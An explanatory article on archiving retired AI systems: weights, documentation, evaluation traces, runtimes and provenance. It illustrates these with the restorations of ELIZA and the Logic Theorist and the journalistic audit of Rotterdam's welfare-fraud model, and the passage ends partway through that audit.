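# What an archive of a retired AI system should keep: weights, documentation, evaluation records, a working runtime and proof of custody

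## What an archive of a retired AI system holds

An archive of a retired AI system is a collection of files and records that lets someone examine the system after its maker has withdrawn it from use. Its users may include historians, scientists who want to repeat an experiment, and courts trying to establish what a program did to a claimant. Libraries and museums have long kept old software for such people. AI systems are harder to keep, partly because of their size and partly because outsiders can use many of the best-known ones only through the maker's service, so they have no copy to keep when that service ends.

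AI models are often retired quickly. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of medical research articles from 2022 to March 2026 for named language models (systems that produce text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT). They found 8,931 mentions of the fifty most frequently mentioned models in 5,242 publications. About 42% of these mentions were of a model that had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years.

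### Weights, checkpoints and the end of a service

Weights are the numbers that training produces. A training program runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats the process. The weights, together with the program that runs them, determine how the model behaves. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training or at its end. Developers usually save many checkpoints, though the public may only ever use one.

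A language model works on numbers, so a tokenizer converts text into numbers for the model and converts the model's output back into text. It cuts text into words and pieces of words and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Inference means using a trained model to get an answer. The program combines the numbers from the tokenizer with the weights to calculate a probability for every piece of text that might come next. It then picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Many services pick partly at random, which is one reason an unchanged model can give two different answers to the same question.

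Deprecation is the notice that a maker will withdraw a model, and retirement is the withdrawal. Neither implies deletion, which is the destruction of the stored weights. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, interprets OpenAI's policy in the same way, with deprecation as the announcement and "shutdown" as the end of service. Usage varies, however. According to vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on vanished models, OpenAI calls a model deprecated once nobody can use it, while Anthropic uses the word only for models still open to existing users. Anyone reading an old notice should therefore look for the date on which requests began to fail.

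How much is lost when a model is retired depends on who else has its weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight open models through one commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had retired four of the eight, and ten of the fifteen models named anywhere in the study. Copies of those weights may well survive elsewhere, but the service no longer runs them, and Sarkar could not prove which weights it had been running.

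A hosted model, which outsiders can query only through its maker's service, leaves them nothing to fall back on. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a project that collects machine-written English and Czech texts, has a policy to match: archive open-weight models whole, and sample hosted ones while they still run. The project missed its chance with the original GPT-3 model, which the paper describes as "probably lost forever". (Lost to outsiders, that is. A missed sample is no evidence that OpenAI deleted the file, and Anthropic, as Kim notes, has committed itself to preserving the weights of the models it retires.)

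### The five components

The obvious thing to keep is a frozen copy of the weights, meaning a checkpoint stored unchanged with the tokenizer, the configuration and any other files it needs to run as it did when the system was in use.

Documentation is what the makers wrote down about the system. It includes the model card and the training records. A model card is a structured document on a model's purpose, training, test results and known limitations, and a system card does the same for a deployed product. The training records cover the data, code and settings.

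Evaluation traces are full records of test runs, including the inputs, settings, outputs, any calls the model made to tools, and the grading. A published result normally gives only the final score. A good trace also identifies the harness, the program that presented the tasks to the model and collected its answers.

The runtime is the software and hardware needed to load the weights and run the model. If the original machine no longer exists, an emulator may replace it. An emulator is a program that imitates an older machine closely enough to run its original software.

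Provenance logs record where each file came from and what people did to it. They rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. In practice, a file's hash changes if any bit of the file changes. A manifest lists every file in the archive with its hash, and a custody log records who held the files, when, and what they did with them.

An archive needs more than the weights, because weights need software to run and the same weights can produce different results in different setups. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* warns researchers who choose open-weight models to be safe that an exact rerun may still depend on the tokenizer, configuration, inference software, hardware and sampling settings. *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics* (2022) adds the order and precision of the arithmetic and how the work is split among processors. Computers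 round as they calculate, so two mathematically equivalent programs can produce slightly different numbers, and a slight difference can change the answer when two candidate words are nearly tied.

Documentation keeps some of its value after the weights are gone. *FAIR principles for AI models with a practical application* defines an accessible model partly as one whose descriptive record people can find even when the model itself is unavailable.

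### Four questions for a later inspector

Which components an archive can do without depends on what somebody will want to find out. Most inspections come down to four questions.

| Question | Components that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this the system that was in use? | Provenance logs, checked against the weights; documentation that identifies the version in service |
| How did its makers build it? | Documentation, above all the training records; earlier checkpoints where they survive |
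| How did it behave then? | Evaluation traces |
| Does it behave the same when run today? | Weights and runtime together, compared with reference outputs from the traces |

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash. *Proof of retention*, a proposal for letting outsiders check that a laboratory still holds a model it promised to keep, acknowledges that the laboratory could register and keep a file of zeros. An inspector therefore needs a record, made while the service was running, that links the file to the service. The service may also have included things outside the weights, such as standing instructions, filters and an interface. The archivists' presentation *Preserving the Past, Generating the Future* calls on OpenAI, Google and Meta to help preserve interfaces and underlying frameworks.

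Evaluation traces are the best evidence of past behaviour because they were recorded at the time. Sarkar kept 293 raw answers from a study of how well models can list the rules and conditions in a prompt. When half the ranked models were no longer available, the main analyses could still be recomputed from those files. Sarkar reckons that half the paper would have been impossible to check from the summary tables alone. But traces cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. The essay on vale.rocks argues for keeping the models too, because people will discover characteristics in later systems and want to look for them in earlier ones. *AI Psychometrics*, which applies personality questionnaires to language models, goes further and treats unrestricted access to local, "frozen" versions as necessary for full inspection.

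There is reasonable doubt about the fourth question, because it is unclear what would count as behaving the same if the original gave a different answer each time. Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, asks whether research libraries need to preserve the models that scholars have used, and points out that knowing a model's name reveals little about what it did in a given project when its output varies from one run to the next.

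Reference outputs are the recorded answers to fixed inputs against which an inspector checks a revived model. Sarkar's measurements suggest that they should include several answers to each input. Sarkar gave each model the same prompt several times and, for any two of its lists, A and B, divided the number of items in both by the number in either, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The average was 0.94 for gemma3:12b and 0.39 for gpt-oss:120b. If someone revives gpt-oss:120b in 2050 and gets a list unlike the archived one, that proves very little, because the original model's lists differed from one another to the same extent. With gemma3:12b, a large mismatch would be a reason to suspect the copy or the runtime. If the archive holds several answers to each input, the inspector can compare their spread with that of the revived model's answers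 and say how confident they are in the verdict.

### What digital preservation already offers

Digital archivists have already dealt with bit rot, the decay of files as storage media break down and magnetic charge fades. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (Candela, Dobreva and colleagues, 2025) names the traditional defences as distributed copies and, where possible, open formats. The archivist recomputes the hash of each copy from time to time and replaces any copy that no longer matches the manifest, using one that does. The copies should not share a building or a company's account, because they could then be lost together.

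An intact file may still be useless if nobody can interpret it. The standard treatment of this problem is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a reference model drawn up by the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, a body of national space agencies, and adopted as the international standard ISO 14721. OAIS requires an archive to keep "representation information" with each digital object, meaning whatever a user needs to turn the bits into something meaningful. That information may itself need further information to be usable. A weights file needs a configuration file and a program that can read both. The program needs a software library such as PyTorch, the library needs an operating system and drivers, and the drivers need a certain kind of chip. OAIS allows the chain to stop at what the archive's expected users, its "designated community", already know and have, but this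 changes over time. Most people who would inspect a model in 2026 have PyTorch, and an archive that relies on this has to keep checking that it remains true.

When the chain breaks, archivists can recreate the old environment (emulation) or convert the material to a format that current software can read (migration), though conversion risks some loss of fidelity. Cohen doubts that either will work for gigantic models that change constantly and that nobody outside the company can download. The constant change is easier to deal with, since a company could save a copy at each change. Size and access would remain problems, and archivists have no ready solution when a holder refuses to hand over the model.

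### Proposals for keeping AI systems

Johnson and Obradovich (2024) started from that refusal in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, a comment in *Nature Communications*. Sarkar recounts that they could not resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew its model text-davinci-003. Other researchers could still inspect their data and code, but could not rerun the process that had generated the data. Johnson and Obradovich ask developers and policy makers to devise ways to withdraw commercial models while balancing the developer's reasonable interest in restricting access against the value of history and of research across versions.

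The essay on vale.rocks describes the arrangements Johnson and Obradovich suggest. Developers would face no penalties for keeping outdated models available. They could deploy an old model on request, with the user paying for access and monitoring. A public body or third party could host old models and gain from economies of scale, or the developer could release the weights. The essay questions nearly all of these proposals. It argues that companies have little incentive to expose models that may embarrass them, that paid access would favour the rich and let a company turn away a hostile journalist, and that demand may be too low to support a third-party host. It considers open release best for preservation, but notes that this might reveal techniques still in use to rivals. These objections are about motive, and they seem right if companies are acting voluntarily. Johnson and Obradovich leave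 it to others to choose a method and work out how to get companies to accept it. Paid access alone would also give users no proof of which weights produced the answers.

Thomas Padilla raised the problem with universities and their libraries in an April 2025 article for *Inside Higher Ed*. As Wiegert (2025) summarizes it in *Preserving AI*, Padilla warns that archivists know how to keep books, data and websites, but that AI systems that update constantly inside closed environments may be lost to future scholars. Padilla also co-wrote the paper by Candela and colleagues, which raises four related questions for heritage institutions. Should they preserve the training data, or only documentation and metadata about it? How much should they keep, and where? How should people who create data document their use of AI when the models keep changing? How does preservation affect the environment? Candela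 and colleagues plan a pilot with several libraries and leave all four questions open. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* offers a partial answer to the last question, which is to store open weights now and run them later, when energy costs less.

The question about training data matters most. From a description of the data, an inspector can learn which sources the makers used, but not whether a particular document was among them, and nobody can retrain a model from it. In their 2024 conference paper *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, Tonkin and Tourte list recreating models from source data first among the purposes of preservation, and that requires the data itself. They also list removing data when the law requires it. These two purposes conflict because people may withdraw consent or ask for erasure. A dataset that contains personal data can therefore shrink lawfully after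 a model has been trained on it, and the preserved version no longer matches the one used in training. Tonkin and Tourte leave open how a curator should honour such requests and what to do about models that leak sensitive data.

They ask for modest measures, arguing that most machine-learning datasets are in the care of staff and students with few resources, and that guidance should suit those people as well as the large companies. Formats for describing models and datasets already exist. It is harder to record the right things at the right time, and the circumstances in which somebody collected a dataset, and what the people in it agreed to, may be extremely hard to establish afterwards. An Australian government standard, *Statement 40*, builds some of this timing into its rules by requiring agencies to identify, in their decommissioning plans, the components that they will shut down, disable,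 reuse or repurpose.

People tend to act late when left to themselves. Kim examined public code changes that moved software projects off retired models, and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. A programmer can still switch to a newer model after the shutdown, but an archivist who waits that long can no longer sample the hosted model.

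## Running ELIZA and the Logic Theorist again on emulated machines

ELIZA and the Logic Theorist are among the oldest AI programs, and nobody planned to preserve either one. Between 2024 and 2026, a few programmers and historians got both running again from paper listings. Neither program has weights, because their authors wrote the rules by hand instead of training a model on examples. A restorer therefore needs the source code (the program as its author wrote it) instead of a weights file. Both programs' source code survived, though it was incomplete or faulty, and the restorers had to find or build nearly everything else.

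### ELIZA's printout and its machine

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the early 1960s. People usually call it the first chatbot, though Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines. The program looks for a keyword in what the user types, splits the sentence into pieces and puts some of them into a template. If the user types "i want a pony", it prints "WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT A PONY". The keywords and templates are in a separate file called the script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist.

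Weizenbaum published the DOCTOR script and a sample dialogue in a 1966 article, but not the program. Other people wrote their own versions. Bernie Cosell's Lisp version spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and in 1977 a magazine printed a BASIC version that hobbyists imitated hundreds of times. For about fifty years, nearly everyone who used ELIZA used a descendant of one of these, and many computer scientists believed the original was written in Lisp.

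*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original ELIZA was recovered. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley opened a box of Weizenbaum's papers and found a printout of a nearly complete program. Anthony Hay, one of the restorers, reports that the folder is dated 1965 and that the code sits between two early DOCTOR scripts. Weizenbaum's estate let the team publish the code.

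ELIZA and its supporting code total about 2,600 lines, mostly without comments. ELIZA itself accounts for only about 420 of them, according to Boing Boing's *Code for ELIZA, the OG chatbot, found* (2025). Much of the rest is SLIP, a list-handling library that Weizenbaum wrote. Text-recognition software worked poorly on the faded print and obscure abbreviations, so Hay and Arthur Schwarz typed in most of the code by hand.

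ELIZA had run on an IBM 7094, a $2.9 million computer, under MIT's operating system CTSS, which let about thirty people use the machine at once. David Pitts had already written an emulator for the 7094, building on work by Paul Pierce, and had CTSS running on it in the early 2000s. Rupert Lane fed each file of ELIZA to the old compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and this exposed many typing errors.

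It also showed that ELIZA used functions nobody had found. One of them, BCDIT, seemed to convert numbers into characters, so the team substituted a routine from the CTSS library. Another, INLST, joins lists, and two of ELIZA's most important routines depend on it. INLST survives in Fortran versions of SLIP, so the team wrote an equivalent in MAD, the language of the printout. A third function, LETTER, was in no manual. The team inferred from how the rest of the code used its results that it sorts characters into 14 classes (an equals sign gives 1, any digit 12, a comma 13), and wrote a function that does so. Then the loader, which puts a program into memory, failed because ELIZA had too many files. CTSS had once had a bigger loader, but the emulated system lacked it, so the team found its source code in copies of old system tapes and compiled it.

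ELIZA ran for the first time in about sixty years, but crashed when someone typed the opening line of the 1966 dialogue. Lane traced the crash to line 1670 of a support file, where a string of zeros was one character too short. On 21 December 2024 he told the team that ELIZA was running again on CTSS.

### The 1966 dialogue as reference output

To check that the program ran correctly, the team needed a recorded conversation to compare its output with. They had none for the two scripts in the printout, so they loaded the script from the 1966 article, corrected its misprints and typed in the user's side of the dialogue that Weizenbaum had published with it. The program was older than this script and transcript, and the team already knew from reading the code that it lacked several features described in the article.

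The restored program followed the published dialogue except in two places. In the transcript reprinted in *Eliza, Part 1* (2011), the 1966 program answered "He says I'm depressed much of the time" with "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". The restored program printed "PRE" and a string of garbage, and sometimes crashed a few turns later. PRE is an instruction in the 1966 script that makes the program expand "I'm" to its full form and then apply the rules for "I", but the older code lacks this instruction. When the team typed "I am" instead, the conversation continued as published. The program also failed on "You are like my father in some ways", to which it replied "= DIT". This is a cross-reference in the script to the rules for another keyword, and the older code does not support cross-references in that position.

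Someone who had read the code would expect both failures and would find a perfect match harder to explain, so the failures are evidence that the restoration is accurate.

ELIZA suits this kind of test because it makes no random choices. Hay reports in *A Certain Counting Mechanism* that the recovered code uses a hash of the last word the user typed to choose among the templates for recalling an earlier remark, although Weizenbaum had written that the program picked one at random. The same inputs in the same order should therefore give the same replies, so one transcript is enough, whereas Sarkar's language models would need several answers to each prompt. A tester also doesn't have to allow for the small numerical differences that can occur when someone reruns a neural network. The tester does have to replay the whole session from the start, because ELIZA works through its templates in turn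 when a user repeats a sentence.

Comparing a restored program's replies with the transcript can expose a bad restoration, but it cannot show that the program is the original. Hay had also written a new ELIZA in C++, following the 1966 article, and it produces the whole dialogue, including the two lines that Weizenbaum's own code fails to reproduce. The comparison also tests only the parts of the program that the conversation used.

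### What came to light when ELIZA ran

The handling of numbers is one part of ELIZA that the 1966 dialogue does not test. If the user types "you are 999 today", the program crashes because SLIP mistakes the number for a pointer (a memory address) and the program goes to whatever is at that address. Lane and colleagues think they would have had great difficulty finding this bug by reading the code, since it arises from the way ELIZA uses SLIP.

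The team also found that users could teach the program. In 1966 Weizenbaum explained that he had named it after the Eliza of *Pygmalion* because a "teacher" could keep improving its language, but he gave no details of this feature. The team had noticed what looked like a script editor in the printout, and when they ran the program they found that the editor was complete and worked. Typing "+" stops the conversation, and seven commands then let the user add, replace, display or rank rules. In the team's sample session, the user added a rule for "hi" and changed its reply to "goodbye" plus the rest of the sentence. The program still answered "hi to all my friends" with a remark about friends, because the keyword "my" ranked higher. After the user gave "hi" a rank of 9, the program answered the same sentence with "GOODBYE TO ALL YOUR FRIENDS". It could also save the edited script to disk.

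Weizenbaum seems to have dropped this feature once CTSS offered text editors. The 1966 article describes a command for opening a text editor that is missing from the printout. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five major versions of ELIZA. Despite long searches, they have not found the source code of the most sophisticated later versions, which could run several scripts at once. MIT and Harvard used these versions in teaching.

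### The Logic Theorist's three versions

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It looks for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. It has three main methods. In substitution, it replaces the variables in an axiom or known theorem to produce the target theorem. In detachment, it infers q from p and p ⊃ q ("p implies q"). In chaining, it infers p ⊃ r from p ⊃ q and q ⊃ r. If it can prove only one of the two premises, the other becomes a new problem, and the search continues until it finds a proof, runs out of problems or reaches a limit.

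The first version of the Logic Theorist appeared in 1956, in a notation for a machine that did not exist. Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students carried out its instructions by hand. The 1957 version ran on the JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation, and its authors reported that it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the relevant part of *Principia*. Stefferud wrote a third version for teaching, added a method for replacing parts of expressions and published the full listing in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1963).

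*Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) points out that the Logic Theorist's JOHNNIAC code is missing and that no thorough emulator of that machine exists. Nobody can therefore rerun the version behind the claim of 38 proofs, and restorers have to use the versions before and after it.

Shrager began with the 1963 version, which is in a language called IPL-V. An emulated IBM 7094 with IPL-V was available, but its IPL-V came without source code or documentation, and when the Logic Theorist failed on it there was no way to find out why. He wrote his own interpreter instead, a program that reads IPL-V instructions and carries them out on a modern computer. Once it had stopped crashing, the program ran but could not prove some very easy theorems. The Logic Theorist is supposed to try things and give up on them, so he could not tell whether a dead end was a bug or a normal part of the search.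 (Shaw had complained of the same difficulty with the original program.)

Shrager used two language models, Gemini and Claude, to go through thousands of lines of execution records. Claude located one fault in the routine that copies lists, but Shrager's version of the routine agreed with the manual. A deck of punched cards from 1962, kept by the Computer History Museum, held the language's built-in functions as people had actually used them. The routine on the cards differed from Shrager's in one respect, and changing one line fixed the fault. The program then proved 16 of the 23 theorems he tried, a result he called historically consistent.

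Shrager's run of the Logic Theorist was less consistent with the original results than he thought. His list of successes includes theorem \*2.13, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had said in 1957 that the program could not prove. While debugging, Shrager had assumed that the 1963 code was right and that any error was in his interpreter, because otherwise every oddity would have had too many possible causes. That was sensible, but the 1963 code also contained errors.

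David Moews found them. He and Shrager describe his work in a second paper that shares the main title *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026). Moews wrote another IPL-V interpreter, in Python, and ran into the same gap in the manual, which apparently never mentions that the list-copying routine (J73 in this paper, J74 in Shrager's earlier one) has to return a pointer to an empty cell when its input is empty. He checked the IPL-V on the emulated 7094 and found that it behaved similarly. He also found a bug in two routines of the 1963 program that made it crash.

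With that bug worked around, Moews ran the program on the input that Stefferud had printed in 1963, and the results almost matched the printed output. Some memory addresses differed. The figures for effort also differed, because the interpreter does not count steps exactly as the old ones did. The output from the emulated 7094 was also very close once he had fixed the program and made up for missing input functions. This is a cleaner test than the one for ELIZA, since the program, input and output all come from the same report.

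The test shows that the interpreter is faithful to the 1963 program, but the program itself sometimes reasons incorrectly. Chaining should derive q ⊃ s from q ⊃ r and r ⊃ s, but the 1963 program accepts any connective in place of the first "⊃". This does no harm with "or", because if q or r is true, and r implies s, then q or s is true. It fails with "≡", which means that two statements are both true or both false. If q and r are false and s is true, then q ≡ r and r ⊃ s both hold, but q ≡ s does not. The faulty rule also explains the surprising proof of \*2.13, "p or not-not-not-p", which chains through an "or". The conclusion is sound, but the original Logic Theorist had no such step.

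The 1956 version needed heavier repairs. Moews had to guess the meaning of some instructions its authors used without defining, and invent others for steps they had described only in words. The substitution routine went into an endless loop when it tried to replace a variable with an expression containing that variable. He stopped this by restricting which variables it could replace, and he rewrote parts of the chaining method. The program could report that a proof existed but could not print it, so he added a way to do so. Moews and Shrager believe this was most likely the first time a machine had run the 1956 program.

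### The 52 theorems

Moews then tried to repeat the 1957 experiment. He gave both restored versions the same 52 theorems in order and, as in the original, let them use every earlier theorem whether or not they had proved it.

| Version | How it ran | Correct proofs out of 52 | Limits on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | New interpreter, with repairs to the program | 40 | No new problems after the count of substitution attempts passes 50 |
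| 1957 | JOHNNIAC (historical claim) | 38 | Time and memory; the authors do not seem to have stated the values |
| 1963 | Emulated IBM 7094, with repairs to the program | 33, plus 2 doubtful | 50 substitution attempts, 50 subproblems, 200,000 interpreter steps |

The doubtful proofs are the proof of \*2.13 and one proof of \*2.2, in which the program leaves unset a variable that it should have set.

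These results make the claim of 38 believable, since programs of the same family score slightly above and slightly below it, but they cannot confirm it. The limits differ, those for 1957 are unknown, and Moews had partly rewritten the program that scored 40. The programs also differ on individual theorems, which the totals do not show. Both restored versions fail on \*2.17, which the 1957 program did prove according to its authors. Moews and Shrager could give individual historical results for only a handful of the 52 theorems. A complete list of the 38 would have been a much better reference output than the total.

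In May 1956 Newell and Simon reported that, judging by their hand simulations, the program would prove the theorems in this part of *Principia*. The restored 1956 version counts against that claim, because it fails on 12 of the first 52. A higher limit might let it find a few more proofs, but the authors later said that at least \*2.13 was out of its reach.

### Emulating, interpreting and rewriting

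The restorers of ELIZA emulated the original machine and ran the old compiler and operating system on it. This preserves behaviour that depends on the machine, such as the crash on numbers, which is caused by the contents of a particular memory location. If the emulator is accurate, this approach gives the best evidence of how the whole system behaved. But it requires much of the original software to have survived, and when a piece without source code fails, as the emulated IPL-V did for Shrager, the restorer may be unable to continue.

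A new interpreter needs only the program's source code and a good description of its language. For the 1956 Logic Theorist it was the only option, because there had never been a machine to emulate. Running a program this way gives evidence about its logic, but not about its speed or memory use. The restorer builds the interpreter from a manual and has to guess at anything the manual leaves out. Moews could check his guess about the list-copying routine because the emulator existed as well. When two runtimes with different origins give nearly the same output, a shared mistake is much less likely, so an archive with the resources to keep both should do so.

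Rewriting a program in a modern language keeps none of the original code. It shows that the published method works, and programmers have done it many times with the Logic Theorist, once in Lisp as early as 1968. But a rewrite can't recover details that the author left out of the publication or got wrong in it. No one working from the 1966 article could have known that ELIZA uses a hash to select its templates, or that it treats the word "but" as a break in the sentence, like a comma or a full stop.

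*Digital Ruins and Critical Code Studies* (Berry, 2025) draws a related distinction between emulation, which reproduces a program's internal logic, and simulation, which reproduces only what its users would see. Berry regards neither as better in itself. That seems right for a museum visitor who wants to talk to ELIZA, and Hay's rewrite is much easier to use than an emulated mainframe. But a historian who wants to know why ELIZA gave a particular answer needs the original code.

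### Whether to repair old bugs

Berry and Ciston (2025) ask in *Reconstructing ELIZA* whether restorers should fix historical bugs. The ELIZA team made only the repairs the program needed to run. They considered fixing the crash on numbers but left it in because the fix would have changed the core of the program. By their count, 96% of the running code is exactly what they found. Lane's repository for the restored program, *eliza-ctss*, keeps the rewritten SLIP functions in a separate folder, with tests, and includes a list of known faults.

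Berry, a member of the ELIZA team, takes guidance from building conservation. The Venice Charter of 1964 allows conservators to reassemble surviving parts but rules out reconstruction. Under that rule, the team could not have written the missing LETTER function, which ELIZA needs to run. Australia's Burra Charter is more useful here because it permits reconstruction where there is enough evidence of the earlier state, provided that people can identify the new work on close inspection. Berry cites Pyramid B at Tula in Mexico, where restorers borrowed features from other sites and misled later scholars who did not know which parts were new.

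For software, he proposes a "reconstruction card", modelled on the model card, that lists everything the restorers added, deleted or changed. Lane has written one for ELIZA. Berry advises against removing code that looks redundant, but the ELIZA team removed more lines than they added, mostly duplicates and functions that ELIZA did not use.

Moews changed more than the ELIZA team did because the 1956 program would not have worked without his changes to substitution and chaining. But such changes can affect which theorems the program proves, whereas a replacement loader should not affect ELIZA's replies. A restorer should therefore keep the unrepaired source, make each repair separately, and state which repairs were in place for each published result. Moews left the invalid chaining rule in the 1963 program and marked the proof that depended on it as doubtful, so readers learn more than they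 would have from a silent correction.

Software is easier than a building to restore without losing the original, because a restorer can repair one copy and leave another alone. Berry warns that people who edit code tend to assume that an untouched original survives somewhere else. The original 1965 ELIZA does survive on paper in a folder at MIT.

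## How outsiders inspected Rotterdam's suspended welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam used its welfare-fraud model until 2021. The model runs in R, a free programming language for statistics, so outsiders didn't have to rebuild an old machine to run it. Getting the files was harder, because the city owned them all and had reasons to keep some private. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining them and published an analysis with the magazine WIRED in March 2023.

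### The model and its suspension

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. In 2017 the city began using a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, that gave each of them a score between 0 and 1. A high score was supposed to mean a high risk that the person was breaking the welfare rules, deliberately or by mistake. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, officials ranked recipients by score and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of those at the top. In some cases, investigators checked bank statements or proof of address. In others, they reportedly visited homes, sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

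Rotterdam took over development of the model from Accenture in 2018, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the main WIRED story, which the Pulitzer Center reprinted. The city retrained the model every year, and the journalists obtained the version deployed in 2020 and 2021. It shared about 70% of its variables with the 2017–2018 version, but someone investigated in 2018 can't use it to find out their score at the time.

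Accounts differ on when and why Rotterdam suspended the model. Lighthouse Reports dates the suspension to mid-2021 and WIRED to late 2021. The city told Lighthouse that its own tests had found bias it could not eliminate, while WIRED points to a critical outside review. Both reasons may be true. The city's court of audit had published its criticism by April 2021, when two members of parliament asked about it (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2021).

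The Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's court of audit, made that criticism in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). The court found that the city had organised responsibility for the fraud model badly and that recipients could not properly see what part the model played in the decision to call them in. It also saw a chance of biased results, for example because the model used low literacy, which can act as a proxy for another attribute. The city accepted all six of the court's recommendations.

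The court also found that nobody could trace the city's choices on ethical questions. In a later answer, kept in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the government said that Rotterdam did vet its variables for usefulness and discrimination but needed to document the vetting better. An inspector with access to the model can see which variables its designers used, but needs a record from the time to learn why they used them.

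### Getting the files

Lighthouse Reports began with records requests. *How We Did It* (2023), its account of the work for the Pulitzer Center, lists what it asked for and what Rotterdam supplied.

| Material | Contents | How the journalists got it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program that trained the model | First records request |
| Variable list | The 315 inputs and their relative importance | First records request |
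| Performance evaluations | The city's own tests of the model's accuracy | First records request |
| Data scientists' handbook | Internal technical guidance | First records request |
| Further documents | Descriptions of the variables, scoring guidelines for caseworkers, a privacy impact assessment | Records requests |
| Model file | The trained model, which calculates the scores | A year of dispute, then agreement in autumn 2022 |
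| Training data | Records of 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, without the results of the investigations | By accident |

The model file, *finale_model.rds*, is the equivalent of a language model's weights. It holds what the training program learned, and without it the source code could not score anyone. The city refused to release it, citing an exemption for material that would help people evade checks. Lighthouse replied that people could hardly change most of the attributes the model used, including age, the most influential one.

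The two sides also negotiated informally. At one point the city agreed to produce artificial training data that the journalists could have used to train a similar model. At another it agreed to let them test the real data on a disconnected computer in its basement and take away only aggregate results. It backed out both times. In September 2022 an independent committee heard the journalists' appeal, and its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model file as a PDF. Days later Rotterdam invited the journalists to the city hall and agreed to hand over the file. The journalists believe they would never have got it through the formal procedure alone.

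Journalists made more than a hundred requests across Europe for code and documentation. Some authorities sent only one of the two. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Authorities usually argued that disclosure would encourage fraud or expose proprietary technology.

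The second argument is common in the United States too. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained contracts for a fraud-detection product sold by Pondera Solutions. The contracts listed validation tests, but when the centre asked for the results, agencies stonewalled or said the results were proprietary or confidential. In Michigan, a lawyer who represented people harmed by the state's unemployment-fraud system said he still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

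### What the documents could establish alone

Before Lighthouse Reports had the model file or the training data, it carried out a partial audit with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO. Lighthouse's *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says this first audit covered data quality, reliability, transparency and accuracy.

The city's own performance evaluations were enough to cast doubt on the model's usefulness. In them, the model was only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. They also included a ROC curve, which shows how many innocent people a model flags at each rate of catching guilty ones. Random selection gives a straight diagonal line, and Rotterdam's curve was only slightly better. Judging from the same tests, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed it for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the 50% figure suggests.

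An inspector could learn from the variable list that 54 of the 315 inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments and that about 20 concerned language. The documentation and code would also show that the program turned any comment from a caseworker into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" counted the same as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would affect a fraud score.

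The source code contained a test for whether the model flagged people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status too often. The code did not show whether the city had used the test. Rotterdam said it had never run it, though it had run similar tests and found some groups over-represented.

The documents also listed age as the most important variable, nearly three times as important as the next. An importance ranking does not show whether being young raises or lowers a person's score, or by how much, so the journalists had to run the model to find out.

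### How the model calculates a score

Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine that combines 500 small decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's record, and the results determine which number the tree assigns. The training program builds the trees one after another, so that each corrects some of the errors of those before it. If fₖ(x) is the number that tree k assigns to person x, the model adds f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₅₀₀(x) and scales the total to a score between 0 and 1.

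*rotterdam risk scores*, a page about a public interface to the model, follows a hypothetical person through one of the model's 500 decision trees. The person had a first child before the age of 17.5, has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days and has fewer than 4.5 "appointment writeups with unique results". This tree adds 0.0066 to the person's score. A single tree is easy to read, but the full model is harder to follow because it has so many trees and a later test may depend on the result of an earlier one. For example, a tree might test whether women have children but test men's finances instead. Becoming a parent can therefore change one person's score greatly and barely affect another's.

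### Changing one attribute at a time

The journalists ran the model on thousands of records and compared the scores. They treated the highest-scoring tenth of the training data as "flagged", as the city had done in its own evaluation, and ran two kinds of test.

In the simple test, they compared groups of real people. A model passes if the probability of being flagged is the same for both groups:

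P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d = 1 means that the model flags the person, and G is the person's group, such as women or men. If the model flags the groups at different rates, the cause may be something other than group membership. For instance, the women on welfare might be younger than the men.

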